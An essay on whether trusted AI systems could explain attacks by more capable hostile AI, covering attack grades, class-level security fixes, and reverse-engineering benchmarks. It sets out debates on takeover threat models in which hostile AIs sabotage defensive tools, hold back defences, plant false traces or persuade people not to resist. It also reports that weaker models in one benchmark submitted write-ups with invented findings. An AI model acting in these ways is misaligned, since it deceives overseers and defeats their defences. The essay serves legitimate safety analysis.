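# Using trusted AI systems to explain attacks that people cannot understand

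## Attacks people would not recognise, and what an explanation must supply

An AI system far more capable than the people defending against it could harm them by methods they would not recognise as an attack. Its target might be a computer network, the equipment in a laboratory, or the judgement of the people in charge. After an attack, defenders normally study it and change their systems so that it cannot succeed again, which requires someone on their side to understand it. Some researchers propose that other AI systems that the defenders trust could analyse the attack and explain it to people. How well that would work depends on how hard the attack is to understand and what the defenders need to know about it.

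### Three grades of attack

The usual example is an air conditioner. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), an entry on the AI safety reference site Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines people of the 11th century trying to cool a house. They could understand a plan to bring in cold river water and run it over nearby surfaces, but they would not recognise even an exact blueprint of an air conditioner as a solution unless someone ran the machine or explained it. They lack the necessary knowledge, not intelligence. The machine depends on the relation between a gas's pressure and its temperature, and on electricity to drive a compressor, and nobody alive then knew about either.

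The example helps to separate three grades of attack:

- An unimagined attack combines facts the defenders already have in a way none of them thought of. When they see the method, they can see why it works.
- An alien attack relies on facts they lack. They could look straight at the method and not expect it to do any harm until somebody taught them those facts.
- An unexplainable attack would stay opaque to people however much anyone taught them.

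A Soviet listening device from 1945 belongs to the mildest grade. A delegation of Soviet children gave the American ambassador in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a microphone inside. The microphone had no power supply and gave off a signal only while someone outside beamed radio waves at it, which made it very hard to detect. The seal hung in the ambassador's study for seven years, and the first clue came by accident, when a British radio operator overheard American conversations on an open channel. Engineers then took the device apart. Its several resonant frequencies confused them for a while, but they got it working without having to discover new physics, and Britain soon had a similar system.

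Yudkowsky calls an agent capable of alien attacks strongly uncontainable. An agent is uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board, although the novice knows that it will not reach out and knock over the pieces. An uncontainable agent need not be more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky notes that a less competent system can also surprise them by searching in unfamiliar places. A strongly uncontainable agent must also have strategies that people would not expect to work even if told exactly what the strategies were, unless they also learned further background facts.

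That definition fits alien attacks. It does not settle whether the further facts would always be enough, so it leaves open whether unexplainable attacks exist. The comparison there would be a chimpanzee in front of an air conditioner, for whom no course in thermodynamics is going to help. (In a trivial sense a person could always follow, with enough paper, the step-by-step workings of some other mind that did understand. Nobody would call that person informed.)

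The definition also concerns what people can judge in advance. Yudkowsky returned to the air conditioner in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, where much of the argument depends on timing. He argued that a plan worth getting from a very capable AI would use things the AI knows and people do not, so people could not work out the plan's effects before carrying it out. Any AI whose plans they could fully check beforehand would be weaker than they are in that domain. This argument about vetting plans applies only partly to explaining attacks. A visitor from the 11th century who stood beside a running air conditioner would feel the cold air and know that the machine worked, but not why. Defenders who have suffered an attack can also observe its effects, and they may have logs, code or a captured device as well. But they must first survive the attack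 and notice that the damage was not an accident.

### Where alien attacks are likely

How likely such attacks are depends on the domain, the area in which the attacker looks for options. Another Arbital entry, *Rich domain*, calls a domain rich relative to human intelligence if its possibilities are too many and too irregular for people to find all the best strategies, and if people's knowledge of its mechanics doesn't let them easily set absolute limits on what could happen.

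Tic-tac-toe, taken as pure logic, meets neither condition. People can play it perfectly, so even the cleverest opponent can only draw. The entry's scale rises from there through chess and Go as pure logic to tic-tac-toe in the real world, then the human brain, the internet and the world at large. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above Go because a real player can take a bribe and a real computer is a physical object with side effects. The entry gives the example of an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, which was meant to produce a clock circuit but instead produced transistors that worked as a radio.

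A large domain is enough to allow attacks that nobody has imagined, but alien attacks depend on rules that people do not know. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* says that rich domains are more likely to have such rules. Logical chess is large enough for a program to surprise any grandmaster, but its rules are complete and public. Human psychology is the standard example of a rich domain with unknown rules. It is complicated, much of it is unmapped, and the ways people have found to exploit it often came as a surprise. An attacker that works by persuasion is therefore more likely to use alien methods than one confined to a board game.

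People in the 10th century could not have worked out the limits of what people in the 20th would be able to do, even though they were the same species, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present generation were the first to know the true laws of the universe. This is a strong argument against anyone who claims to have ruled out surprises everywhere, but a much weaker reason to expect a surprise in any particular area.

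Some domains do seem closed to unfamiliar attacks. Chemists know the rules of ordinary reactions very precisely, and know the underlying molecular dynamics, so they can be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. They can't be as confident about what an unfamiliar compound might do inside a human body. Arbital adds the case of a problem with only one good answer, where wrong guesses don't help narrow the search and there are too many possibilities to try. Superior intelligence helps little with guessing a long random password, for example, as long as guessing is the only way in. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why no other civilisation has shown itself, has almost no bearing on network security, but it is weak evidence against undiscovered physical laws that allow faster-than-light travel, because such laws would make the silence harder to explain.

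Computer security falls somewhere between chemistry and psychology. People wrote the rules of every program and can read them, so attacks are more likely to be unimagined than alien. Alien attacks are more likely where software interacts with the physics of its hardware or the minds of its users.

### Learning from one attack to stop its whole class

Defenders who understand an attack can often change their systems so that no attack of the same kind works, instead of only blocking a repeat of it. This is class-level learning. SQL injection is an example of an attack that can be handled this way. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it with commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds each command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. If a visitor types a fragment of SQL where the form asked for a name, the fragment changes the command, and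 the visitor may be able to read or delete the records.

One response is to filter what visitors type and strip out anything that looks like a command. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert that the US agencies CISA and the FBI issued after one such campaign had affected thousands of organisations, describes filters as brittle, hard to enforce at scale and frequently open to bypass. Another response is the prepared statement, which the database system MySQL introduced in 2004. The program fixes the command in advance, with gaps for the visitor's text, and supplies that text separately as data, so the database never treats it as a command. A filter depends on somebody listing the bad inputs, whereas a prepared statement also works against inputs nobody has thought of yet. Devising it required somebody to understand that the trouble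 lies in mixing commands with data.

Without that understanding, defenders can only block what they saw. This happens even when experts are fixing familiar kinds of flaw. Maddie Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero, reviewed the 18 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists) disclosed in the first half of that year. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, and four were variants of zero-days from the year before. In a Windows case and a Chromium case, the patch blocked the path that the demonstration exploit took but left the underlying fault in place, so attackers reached it by another path. In an iPhone case, the fix checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. Poor understanding did not cause every variant. In two cases, later changes undid a sound patch.

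Those engineers had the source code and understood the concepts behind the attack. Defenders facing an alien attack would not fully have either advantage. They could record every step and still not know which steps mattered. They would then have no way to tell a variant from an unrelated event, or a real fix from one the attacker could bypass the next day.

Removing a whole class of flaws can bring very large gains. Memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, have long been the largest group of serious flaws in systems software. Google's Android team has been writing new code in Rust, a language that prevents most of them. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that these flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, and estimates their density at 0.2 per million lines of Rust, against roughly 1,000 per million lines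 of C and C++. The ratio is rough, because the Rust figure rests on a single near-miss in about five million lines and people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code. But even if it overstates the difference tenfold, the density in Rust would still be about 500 times lower.

An explanation can teach defenders about a whole class of attacks, but someone still has to apply the remedy. SQL injection ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before, even though MySQL has supported prepared statements for more than two decades.

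### What the defenders need to be told

To support class-level learning, an explanation of an attack must supply four things. SQL injection shows what each amounts to in practice.

| The explanation must supply | In the case of SQL injection |
|---|---|
| The cause of the harm | The database ran a visitor's text as part of a command |
| The conditions the attack needs | A program that builds commands by joining pieces of text, and a way for outsiders' text to reach it |
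| The wider class it belongs to | Every command built in that way, in any program |
| A countermeasure that people can test | Prepared statements; testers repeat the old attack, try new variants, and see whether any of them runs |

Security researchers arrived at much the same list from experience. Stone (2020) set out the template that Project Zero uses for zero-days. It covers the class of bug, how to trigger it and what it allows, the method of exploitation, any variants, whether a structural change could eliminate the whole class, and how someone might have detected the attack while the flaw was still unknown. It also includes a guess at how the attacker found the flaw, which may help predict where the same attacker will look next.

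A short explanation of one bug can help find others with the same cause. In *Squeezing Juicy Variant Bugs Out of Modern Browsers*, Zheng, Toffalini and colleagues describe a tool that needs only four places in the code from an existing bug report: the context, the assumption the programmer made, the step that violates it, and the step where the violation does damage. Using such patterns, the tool searched all of Chromium, about 46 million lines, in 12 minutes. The project found 24 new bugs, which had survived for 5.2 years on average. One search started from a flaw reported in August 2024. Over the next month, human bug hunters had found related bugs, all in similar-looking parts of the code. They understood the flaw but defined its class too narrowly, and four months later the tool found another bug that had the same cause but looked different.

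An explanation of an alien attack must also teach people the facts they are missing, because the cause will make no sense without them. Someone from the 11th century needs to learn about pressure and temperature before "the compressor cools the air" is any use. The testable countermeasure is most useful here, because a listener who cannot follow the physics can still test a prediction, such as that the air will turn warm if the compressor stops. However, passing a test that only repeats the original attack proves less than it seems to, as the patches in Stone's review show.

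### The systems that would do the explaining

An explainer is an AI system that studies an attack and tells the defenders how it works. It would have to be comparably capable, meaning close enough to the attacker in ability to work out its methods after the fact, though perhaps not to invent them. The engineers who dismantled the Soviet microphone were in roughly that position relative to its designer. The explainer would also have to be trusted, meaning that the defenders rely on it because they have grounds to think it is not working against them. They could still be misled if those grounds are mistaken, or if the system is honest but wrong.

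Two fields of research could help people find good grounds for trusting an explanation. Scalable oversight develops methods for judging AI work that people could not judge unaided, such as having a second system criticise the first one's answer. Interpretability studies what an AI system computes and represents internally, which might reveal something the explainer worked out but omitted from its explanation. Both get harder as the system becomes more capable, and an explainer has to be capable enough to keep up with the attacker.

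## The case for AI explainers

People who expect AI to help defenders have mostly thought about prevention, where a trusted system detects a hostile one in time to stop it. Explaining an attack afterwards is harder because people have to understand the explanation, but easier because the attack has left evidence.

### A capable system on each side

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responds to a widely discussed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. He objects that its darker ending assumes everyone else's defences stay roughly the same while the leading AI gains enormous powers and kills almost everyone in 2030. Yet the same scenario has medicine curing cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin asks what would happen if both sides had enormous powers.

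Buterin also considers an attack in which a superhuman AI persuades people not to defend themselves. He thinks the persuader should have to face "you plus a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer acting on your behalf". The analyser would run on the person's own device and be loyal to that person. An early version is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. Buterin concedes that getting everyone to use such tools within a few years would be very hard. He suggests it may be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions, many of whom already consult several AIs.

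David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, makes a similar case by comparing AIs to lawyers. In a podcast interview with the engineering company Jacobs (2023), he argued that ethical rules built into a superintelligent AI would fail because the AI would interpret them to suit itself, as a clever lawyer would. But people attacked by a clever lawyer already know to hire one of their own. Brin sees the same pattern in science, markets and elections, where rivals have reasons to expose each other's faults. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), he predicted that soon only AIs would be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating. Rival AIs would improve along with the systems they watched, while human regulators would fall behind.

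Brin thinks an AI needs a motive to check another AI, so pointing one chatbot at another isn't enough. He would make each AI a separate individual, with an identity tied to specific hardware, and reward it with computing power for exposing the others. In *The Future Is Not Determined by AI's Capabilities*, Brin (2026) still held that only this kind of competition had ever restrained powerful people.

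In the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, an online exchange among AI researchers, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that a machine built solely to neutralise a hostile superintelligence would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. That claim is too strong, because a specialist has the advantage as long as the task stays the same, and an attacker can usually change the task. The task no longer changes after an attack, so LeCun's reasoning supports using specialised AI to explain attacks more than using it to stop them.

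LeCun has since put the idea more simply, as "my good AI against your bad AI", in an interview excerpted in Perrigo's *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist* (2024). He compared the good AIs to police and armies. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if powerful AI were free to download. LeCun replied that many Americans have very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly. On super-persuasion, he argued in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024) that the hostile AI would never reach its target, because it would have to go through the target's AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would discard the message like spam.

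LeCun's assistant and Buterin's analyser would not have to teach their users anything, just as a spam filter protects people who have no idea how it works. LeCun's and Buterin's arguments support the idea that one capable AI can recognise what another is doing. The case for explainers also depends on the claim that an attack is easier to understand in hindsight than to invent.

### Why hindsight helps

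An attacker looking for a new method has to search through many ideas, most of which don't work, and may find none that does. An explainer already knows that the attack worked, what its target was and what effects it had. Every trace of the attack rules out mechanisms that would not have left it.

LeCun made a related argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast that merely knowing something is possible makes it worth the effort of doing it. His example was AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, which other groups reproduced within three months without especially detailed information. This gives the hindsight claim some support, but those groups only needed a program that played well, by whatever method. An explainer that reproduces the damage by a different method from the attacker's has found a second vulnerability, and the one the attacker used remains unfixed.

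A made-up example shows how much evidence can help. Suppose that about a million mechanisms could have caused some damage to a computer, and that the explainer has no reason to favour any of them. One bit of evidence halves the list. Twenty halvings take a million candidates down to one (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), so identifying the mechanism takes about 20 bits. The defenders recover four traces, worth 15 bits in all:

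| Trace | Share of mechanisms that would leave it | Bits | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The damage began when someone opened a certain file | 1 in 16 | 4 | 65,536 |
| The computer sent nothing over the network | 1 in 8 | 3 | 8,192 |
| Something overwrote one region of memory | 1 in 64 | 6 | 128 |
| A computer with a different processor came to no harm | 1 in 4 | 2 | 32 |

The explainer now has 32 mechanisms to test and can expect to find the right one after about 16 tests on average. With no evidence, it would need about half a million. At an hour per test, the search would take less than a day with the evidence and about 60 years without it. The bits add up this way only if the traces are independent, so two logs of the same event count as one trace.

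The comparison favors the explainer a little, because the explainer has to find the mechanism the attacker used, while the attacker could have settled for any that worked. If a thousand of the million candidates would have worked, an attacker trying them at random would find one after about a thousand attempts, which is still far more than the explainer's 16. But if the defenders had recovered only five bits, the explainer would have 32,768 candidates left and would need about 16,000 tests, so the attack would be harder to explain than to invent.

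An attacker who knows this will try to leave few traces, or will plant false ones. A false trace can do more damage than a missing one, because it makes the explainer rule out the true mechanism, and no amount of genuine evidence will restore it. The explainer can guard against a single false trace by keeping every candidate that fits at least three of the four traces. In the example, that raises the number of candidates from 32 to about 2,850.

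With an alien attack, the list of candidate mechanisms may not include the true one. Somebody in the 11th century could have written down a million ways to cool a house without thinking of a compressor, and evidence would only have narrowed them to 32 wrong answers. Testing all 32 would at least show that the list was incomplete. Traces can also suggest new candidates. An air conditioner blows hot air out of the back, which strongly suggests that it moves heat from one place to another, but only to someone capable of making that inference. The explainer therefore has to be about as capable as the attacker, because careful elimination doesn't help a system that can't think of the right mechanism even with the evidence in front of it.

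### From traces to a tested remedy

Much of the early work would resemble reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program operates without its original source code. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that describes human reverse engineers as exploring the program, forming hypotheses and then checking them. An explainer would begin with the same steps.

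Suppose that a secret encryption key leaks from a company's server, and that the attacker worked it out from tiny differences in how long the server took to answer. Security engineers know about such timing attacks today, but the method would baffle anyone who thought a program could reveal only what it was written to send. The explainer would go through six steps:

1. It collects the traces. The logs show no break-in, only a very large number of ordinary-looking requests before the leak.
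2. It proposes mechanisms, such as a bribed employee, a flaw that exposed the server's memory, or something about the requests themselves.
3. It reproduces the effect. It sets up a copy of the server with a new key, sends similar requests and tries to recover the key from the response times. Then it makes every response take equally long. If timing was the cause, the attack should now fail.
4. It generalises to a class. The key leaked because the length of a computation depended on a secret. Other programs may have the same fault, and a device's power consumption can give away a secret in much the same way.
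5. It teaches people the missing fact, which here is that the time a program takes is also information for anyone who can measure it.
6. It tests a countermeasure. Engineers rewrite the program so that its running time no longer depends on the key, and the explainer attacks the new version with variants as well as the original method.

An explainer could do the first three steps with little human help. A successful reproduction is good evidence even if nobody follows the reasoning that led to it. The fourth step is easier to get wrong without noticing, as happened with several patches in Stone's review.

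Some attacks don't allow the third step. The explainer can't rerun an act of persuasion on the same victim, who has already heard the argument, and it shouldn't rerun a lethal attack on anyone. In these cases it would have to use simulations or look for similar cases, and its conclusions would be less certain.

### How well AI does the early steps

Doria and colleagues tested nine AI models on two small programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. One program used its own encrypted communication protocol, and the other was an encrypted file manager. Both had weaknesses that an outsider could combine to reach protected data. The models used IDA Pro, a standard tool for analysing compiled programs, and had a description of the task but no advice on strategy. Each model tried each program five times and wrote up what it had found. Another model, GPT-5.1, marked the write-ups against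 a seven-point checklist of how much the model had understood, and agreed with human annotators on 94.5% of a sample of 200 judgements.

These were the average scores out of seven for the people and for four of the models:

| | Protocol program | File manager |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
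| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |

The researchers ranked people by points scored per unit of time. On both programs, the three best models scored within a point of the top ten people or beat them. The models took about 11 minutes per program, while the top people averaged 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other.

The other models were far less reliable. In 17 runs, a model scored zero. In 12 of those, it made real use of its tools at most twice, then submitted a full write-up with invented findings. Someone who saw only the write-up might not have noticed. All these failures came from open-weight models, which anyone can download. This complicates Buterin's plan to give people an analyser on their own device. Kimi K3 is open-weight and did very well, but it needs data-centre hardware. The two models small enough to run on a single graphics processor scored between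 0 and 3.4.

Part of the problem was how the models accessed the evidence. One of those two small models, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 3.2 on the protocol program when it had to request the code piece by piece. It averaged 6.8 when the researchers gave it the whole program at once, translated into readable code. No model showed a comparable improvement on the file manager.

The successful models also worked quite differently from people. When top human analysts looked at a function in the protocol program, they had looked at it before about 86% of the time, compared with 8% for the three best models. People renamed things and added notes as they worked, which the best models never did, although they had the tools. An AI may therefore reach the right answer without leaving a record that a person could follow, and the teaching would have to start from scratch.

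The test covers only the first two steps of an explainer's work, because the models could read the programs but not run them. The programs were already public, so the models may have seen the source code in training. The programs were also small. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that the readable code for 1.9% of Linux system programs and 39.1% of Windows applications was too long for even the largest models to process at once.

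Attackers also disguise their code and design some of it to resist analysis. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 48 papers and found that models regularly invented details and were poorly grounded in what the machine does. It lists faithful explanation as an open problem. The survey covers only peer-reviewed work, which tends to lag behind the newest models.

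People are also applying the same skill to old video games. A writer quoted on Simon Willison's weblog welcomes AI that can turn a finished game back into source code, because people can then modify the game and move it to other machines. The writer expects this to work on any software, which would include the software attackers use.

Games are an unusually favourable case, however, because a computer can check the rebuilt version against the original, so the AI can keep trying until the two agree. Few attacks come with such a good test. Even a perfect reconstruction leaves the fourth and fifth steps undone, since someone still has to work out which part of the code does the harm, and why.

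### What the case depends on

Buterin, Brin and LeCun all assume that the defenders' AI is nearly as good as the attacker's. Buterin says that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else, so he wants AI capabilities to spread and distrusts plans for one well-meaning lab to win the race. Brin wants rivals of roughly equal strength. LeCun expects progress to be gradual and breakthroughs to spread quickly, which would keep bad actors from having better technology than everyone else. Critics doubt that the gap between attackers' and defenders' AI would stay so small.

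How much weaker than the attacker an explainer can be probably depends on the domain. In software, people wrote the rules, so a somewhat weaker explainer has a fair chance of identifying the mechanism once it sees the traces. In biology or psychology, the mechanism may depend on a fact that only the attacker has discovered, so even a slightly weaker explainer could miss it.

The defenders also need evidence that the explainer can access. In practice, this means logs that the attacker can't erase, a captured copy of any code or device, and a safe place to rerun the attack. Victims may be reluctant to share such material because it often contains their secrets. Gemma improved from 3.2 to 6.8 with no change to the model, which suggests that better access can sometimes make up for a weaker explainer.

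An AI explainer learns from the first attack, so it also needs that attack to leave some defenders. Buterin's three conditions for broader defences such as air filtering apply here too. The hostile AI must not already control the local authorities responsible for physical security, must not be able to disable everyone's defences at once, and must not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

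Even a capable, well-informed explainer is useful only if it is on the defenders' side. Buterin would have it run locally and answer to its user, Brin would reward it for exposing other AIs, and LeCun would have people set its objectives and correct them when they are wrong. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Stuart Russell called the idea of special protector robots terrifying. Yoshua Bengio took him to mean that such machines would have weapons and could themselves have the wrong goals.

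That objection is weaker against an explainer, which needs no weapons and no authority to act on what it finds. It would still have a working copy of the attack, because its job includes reproducing the effect. It could also do serious harm just by naming the wrong cause, since the defenders would then design their countermeasures for that cause.

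## The case against relying on AI explainers

Critics doubt that defenders would have an explainer that is both capable enough to understand an attack that people cannot and safe to rely on. They argue that people could not check its advice, that any system safe enough to use would be too weak, that the defenders' AI would come from the same source as the attacker, and that it would come too late. Critics first raised most of these objections against broader plans to defend the world with AI, so some apply to explaining attacks better than others.

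### Advice that people cannot check

*AGI Ruin* claims that people cannot vet a powerful AI's plans as one step in an argument about saving the world. Yudkowsky assumes that somebody will eventually build an AI that kills everyone unless something stops them. He argues that whoever builds a safe AI first must therefore use it for a pivotal act, one large enough to prevent this. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He doesn't recommend it, but thinks it shows roughly how much power a pivotal act needs.

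People can't yet perform any act powerful enough to save the world, so an AI's plan for one would have to use knowledge they lack. Inspecting the plan closely won't make it safe, because its effects depend on a world that nobody fully understands, and because an AI that understands its situation can choose what it shows them. Yudkowsky concludes that no AI output is both that powerful and safe to use because people have checked it.

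An explanation changes nothing until somebody acts on it, so people can take their time examining it. A countermeasure to an alien attack is more like one of Yudkowsky's plans, since it may rely on the same unfamiliar facts as the attack. Suppose an explainer traces an outbreak of illness to an unfamiliar compound and recommends a second compound that blocks the first. A trial can show that the second compound works. It is much harder to show that it has no other effects over ten years or in combination with substances nobody thought to test. Engineers did not have this worry about prepared statements, because they understood everything the statements did.

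In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that Yudkowsky's claim about checking was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because verifying a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every area of research. He also rejected the idea of a pivotal act. He argued that safe AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing safety research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up opportunities a hostile AI might otherwise have used to grow.

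The case for AI explainers is much stronger if they don't have to enable a pivotal act, whoever is right about how well people can check their explanations. No single explanation then has to save the world, so defenders can act only on the ones they can check and still be better off than with none. But the explanations they can't check will probably be of the attacks they understand least, where they most need help.

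Christiano also questioned how much AI systems would know that people don't. He thought they might gain most of their scientific knowledge through a process that human scientists would recognise, in which case attacks that people can't understand on their own would be rarer and easier to explain. But he is not optimistic about surviving the first attack, because he sees a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity to resist.

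### Too weak to help or too strong to trust

*AGI Ruin* gives a sponge as an example of an object that is perfectly safe but won't stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later. Yudkowsky thinks most proposals for safe AI share this fault. A system weak enough to be harmless can't prevent such a disaster, and one strong enough to prevent it is safe only if its builders have succeeded in making it so.

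Yudkowsky put this dilemma to Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, who had proposed using many different AI systems to check one another. Yudkowsky accepted that fairly weak systems might fail to conspire, but asked how anyone could then use them to stop a stronger AI six months later.

Drexler answered that such systems could still be excellent at tasks with limited time and resources, such as engineering design, strategic planning, and attack-and-defence exercises. People could use them to build strong physical defences before a hostile AI appeared. The defenders would move first, and could gather as many resources as they liked and limit what was left for later attackers. Whatever a stronger AI then planned would have little effect. Another participant agreed that focused systems might be enough, but expected less careful researchers to build a general one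 first unless the focused approach received about a hundred times as much money and effort.

Drexler's reply works better for building defences than for explaining attacks. People would choose which problems his systems worked on, and when. An explainer has to understand what a possibly stronger system did, in whatever domain the attacker chose. Hindsight reduces the ability the explainer needs, but may not reduce it enough.

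An explainer also has to think about subjects that Yudkowsky would rather keep away from any AI. The approach he considered least bad was an AI that thought only about nanotechnology, with an alarm that went off if it started to think about minds. He expected this to fail too, but preferred it to having AIs catch each other's deceptions, which would require them to reason about conflict, deception and other minds. An explainer has to reason about the same subjects to work out what the attacker wanted, what it expected the defenders to notice, and which traces are false.

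An explainer's skills are also hard to limit to defence. *AGI Ruin* compares this to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how, in October 2026, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the update. Writing those exploits required working out what the fixes protected against, which is also a defender's job.

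The dilemma still leaves room for systems that are useful but can't overpower anyone. The models that matched top human analysts in Doria and colleagues' tests are already useful, and they are far from able to take over the world. Christiano expects a wide range of ability between useful and catastrophically dangerous, and thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how much AI will contribute within it. An explainer in that range could deal with attackers of about its own ability. Against a far stronger attacker, defenders would have to choose between an explainer that can't follow the attack and one they have little reason to trust.

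### Defences from the same source as the attack

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, objected that nobody in the AI 2027 scenario, which Buterin had criticised, could supply Buterin's analyser. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent both wrongly believe that their AIs are safe. Kokotajlo argued that no other company would have an AI that was both trustworthy and nearly as capable as OpenBrain's. DeepCent had raced as hard as OpenBrain, so its AI would have hostile goals too, and American leaders would not and should not trust a Chinese analyser anyway.

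Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, extended this argument in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post. Buterin's defences depend on new technology, all of which comes from AI in the scenario. The best AIs are allied with one another, so if a defence would block their takeover, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Demski doubted that having hundreds of AI companies would solve the problem, because they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

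Some models from different companies may have more in common than they appear to. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of another. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) reports a widespread belief that Chinese labs owe much of their progress to distilling other companies' models, though several of the labs deny this. If the belief is correct, a defender who consults a Chinese model for a second opinion on an American one may get a less independent opinion than expected.

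A common origin could greatly reduce the chance that at least one AI is not hostile. Suppose five labs each build a capable AI, and each AI has a 30% chance of not being hostile. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one is not hostile is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If all five labs use the same methods, and those methods either work for everyone or fail for everyone, the probability is only 30%. The real figure would probably fall between the two.

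Thane Ruthenis expected that a hostile superintelligence would sabotage any tools people asked it to build for checking its promises, even if they demanded mathematical proof that the tools worked. A proof can show that a program meets a written specification, but people still have to trust the software that checks the proof and understand what the specification means. He expected the AI to exploit bugs in that software and predictable mistakes in human thinking. Programmers can make a proof checker small enough to examine line by line, so misunderstanding the specification may be the greater danger. His argument is a good reason not to accept an explanation without checking it when it comes from a system already known to be hostile, but it doesn't show that every available explainer would be hostile.

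Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of AI takeover, thought people might catch an AI holding back. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list separately. If the experts' list included an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it not to.

Kokotajlo doubted that the evidence would convince anyone. He argued that outside experts could list ten good ways for OpenAI to limit its power, and OpenAI would probably be doing none of them, yet most people wouldn't conclude that it was evil. A hostile AI could likewise work conspicuously on many defences and neglect only the ones that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden replied that a company's entire staff has far more influence over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted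 this, but he had imagined a company whose leaders trusted the AI while a few junior employees worried.

Davidson's test is also limited for alien attacks, because human experts can notice a missing idea only if they could have had it themselves. If the best defence depends on a fact that nobody knows, that defence will be missing from both lists.

One capable AI that wasn't hostile would considerably improve the defenders' position. It could examine the other AIs' tools, point out defences they had neglected, and explain their attacks. Davidson saw this as a reason not to merge all advanced AI development into one project, since Buterin's approach might need only one lab to succeed. If every capable system is hostile, adding more helps only if they fail to cooperate against people, and whether they would cooperate is a separate dispute.

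People would still have to identify the honest system, because a hostile one could accuse it of lying. Finnveden expected that beyond some level of capability, people probably couldn't judge such accusations. Experiments could settle some of them. If one AI predicts that replacing a certain component will stop an attack, and another predicts that it won't, engineers can replace the component and test the attack without knowing which AI to trust.

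### Arriving too late

Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly AI and its developer could defeat any particular attack, such as a bioweapon, if they prepared countermeasures quickly enough. But he fears that defenders six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Even then, he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a careful company by more than three months.

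Davidson replied that broad physical infrastructure takes years to build and an AI takeover would too, so six months may not decide the matter. This reply is most convincing when the attacker has to build something large, such as factories or an army of robots, because the defenders could see it being built and ask their explainer what it was for. It is much weaker against an attack through software or persuasion, which can use computers and people already in place.

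Defence can be slow even when a remedy exists. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and withheld the methods. Replacement standards based on different mathematics were already available, but even on an accelerated plan, the companies expect to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027. An executive order had brought the US federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* (2026). MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* (2026) adds that some hardware security components may be impossible to update after purchase.

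US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Still, an attacker who knew the methods might not have to build anything, while defenders have to replace equipment all over the world. In a case like this, the time it takes to replace infrastructure hurts the defenders.

The same case offers some support for Drexler. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* (2026) cites the internet company Cloudflare as saying that 73% of the human traffic reaching its network already used the newer kind of encryption. That encryption was designed to resist quantum computers, and it turned out to lack the newly found weaknesses too.

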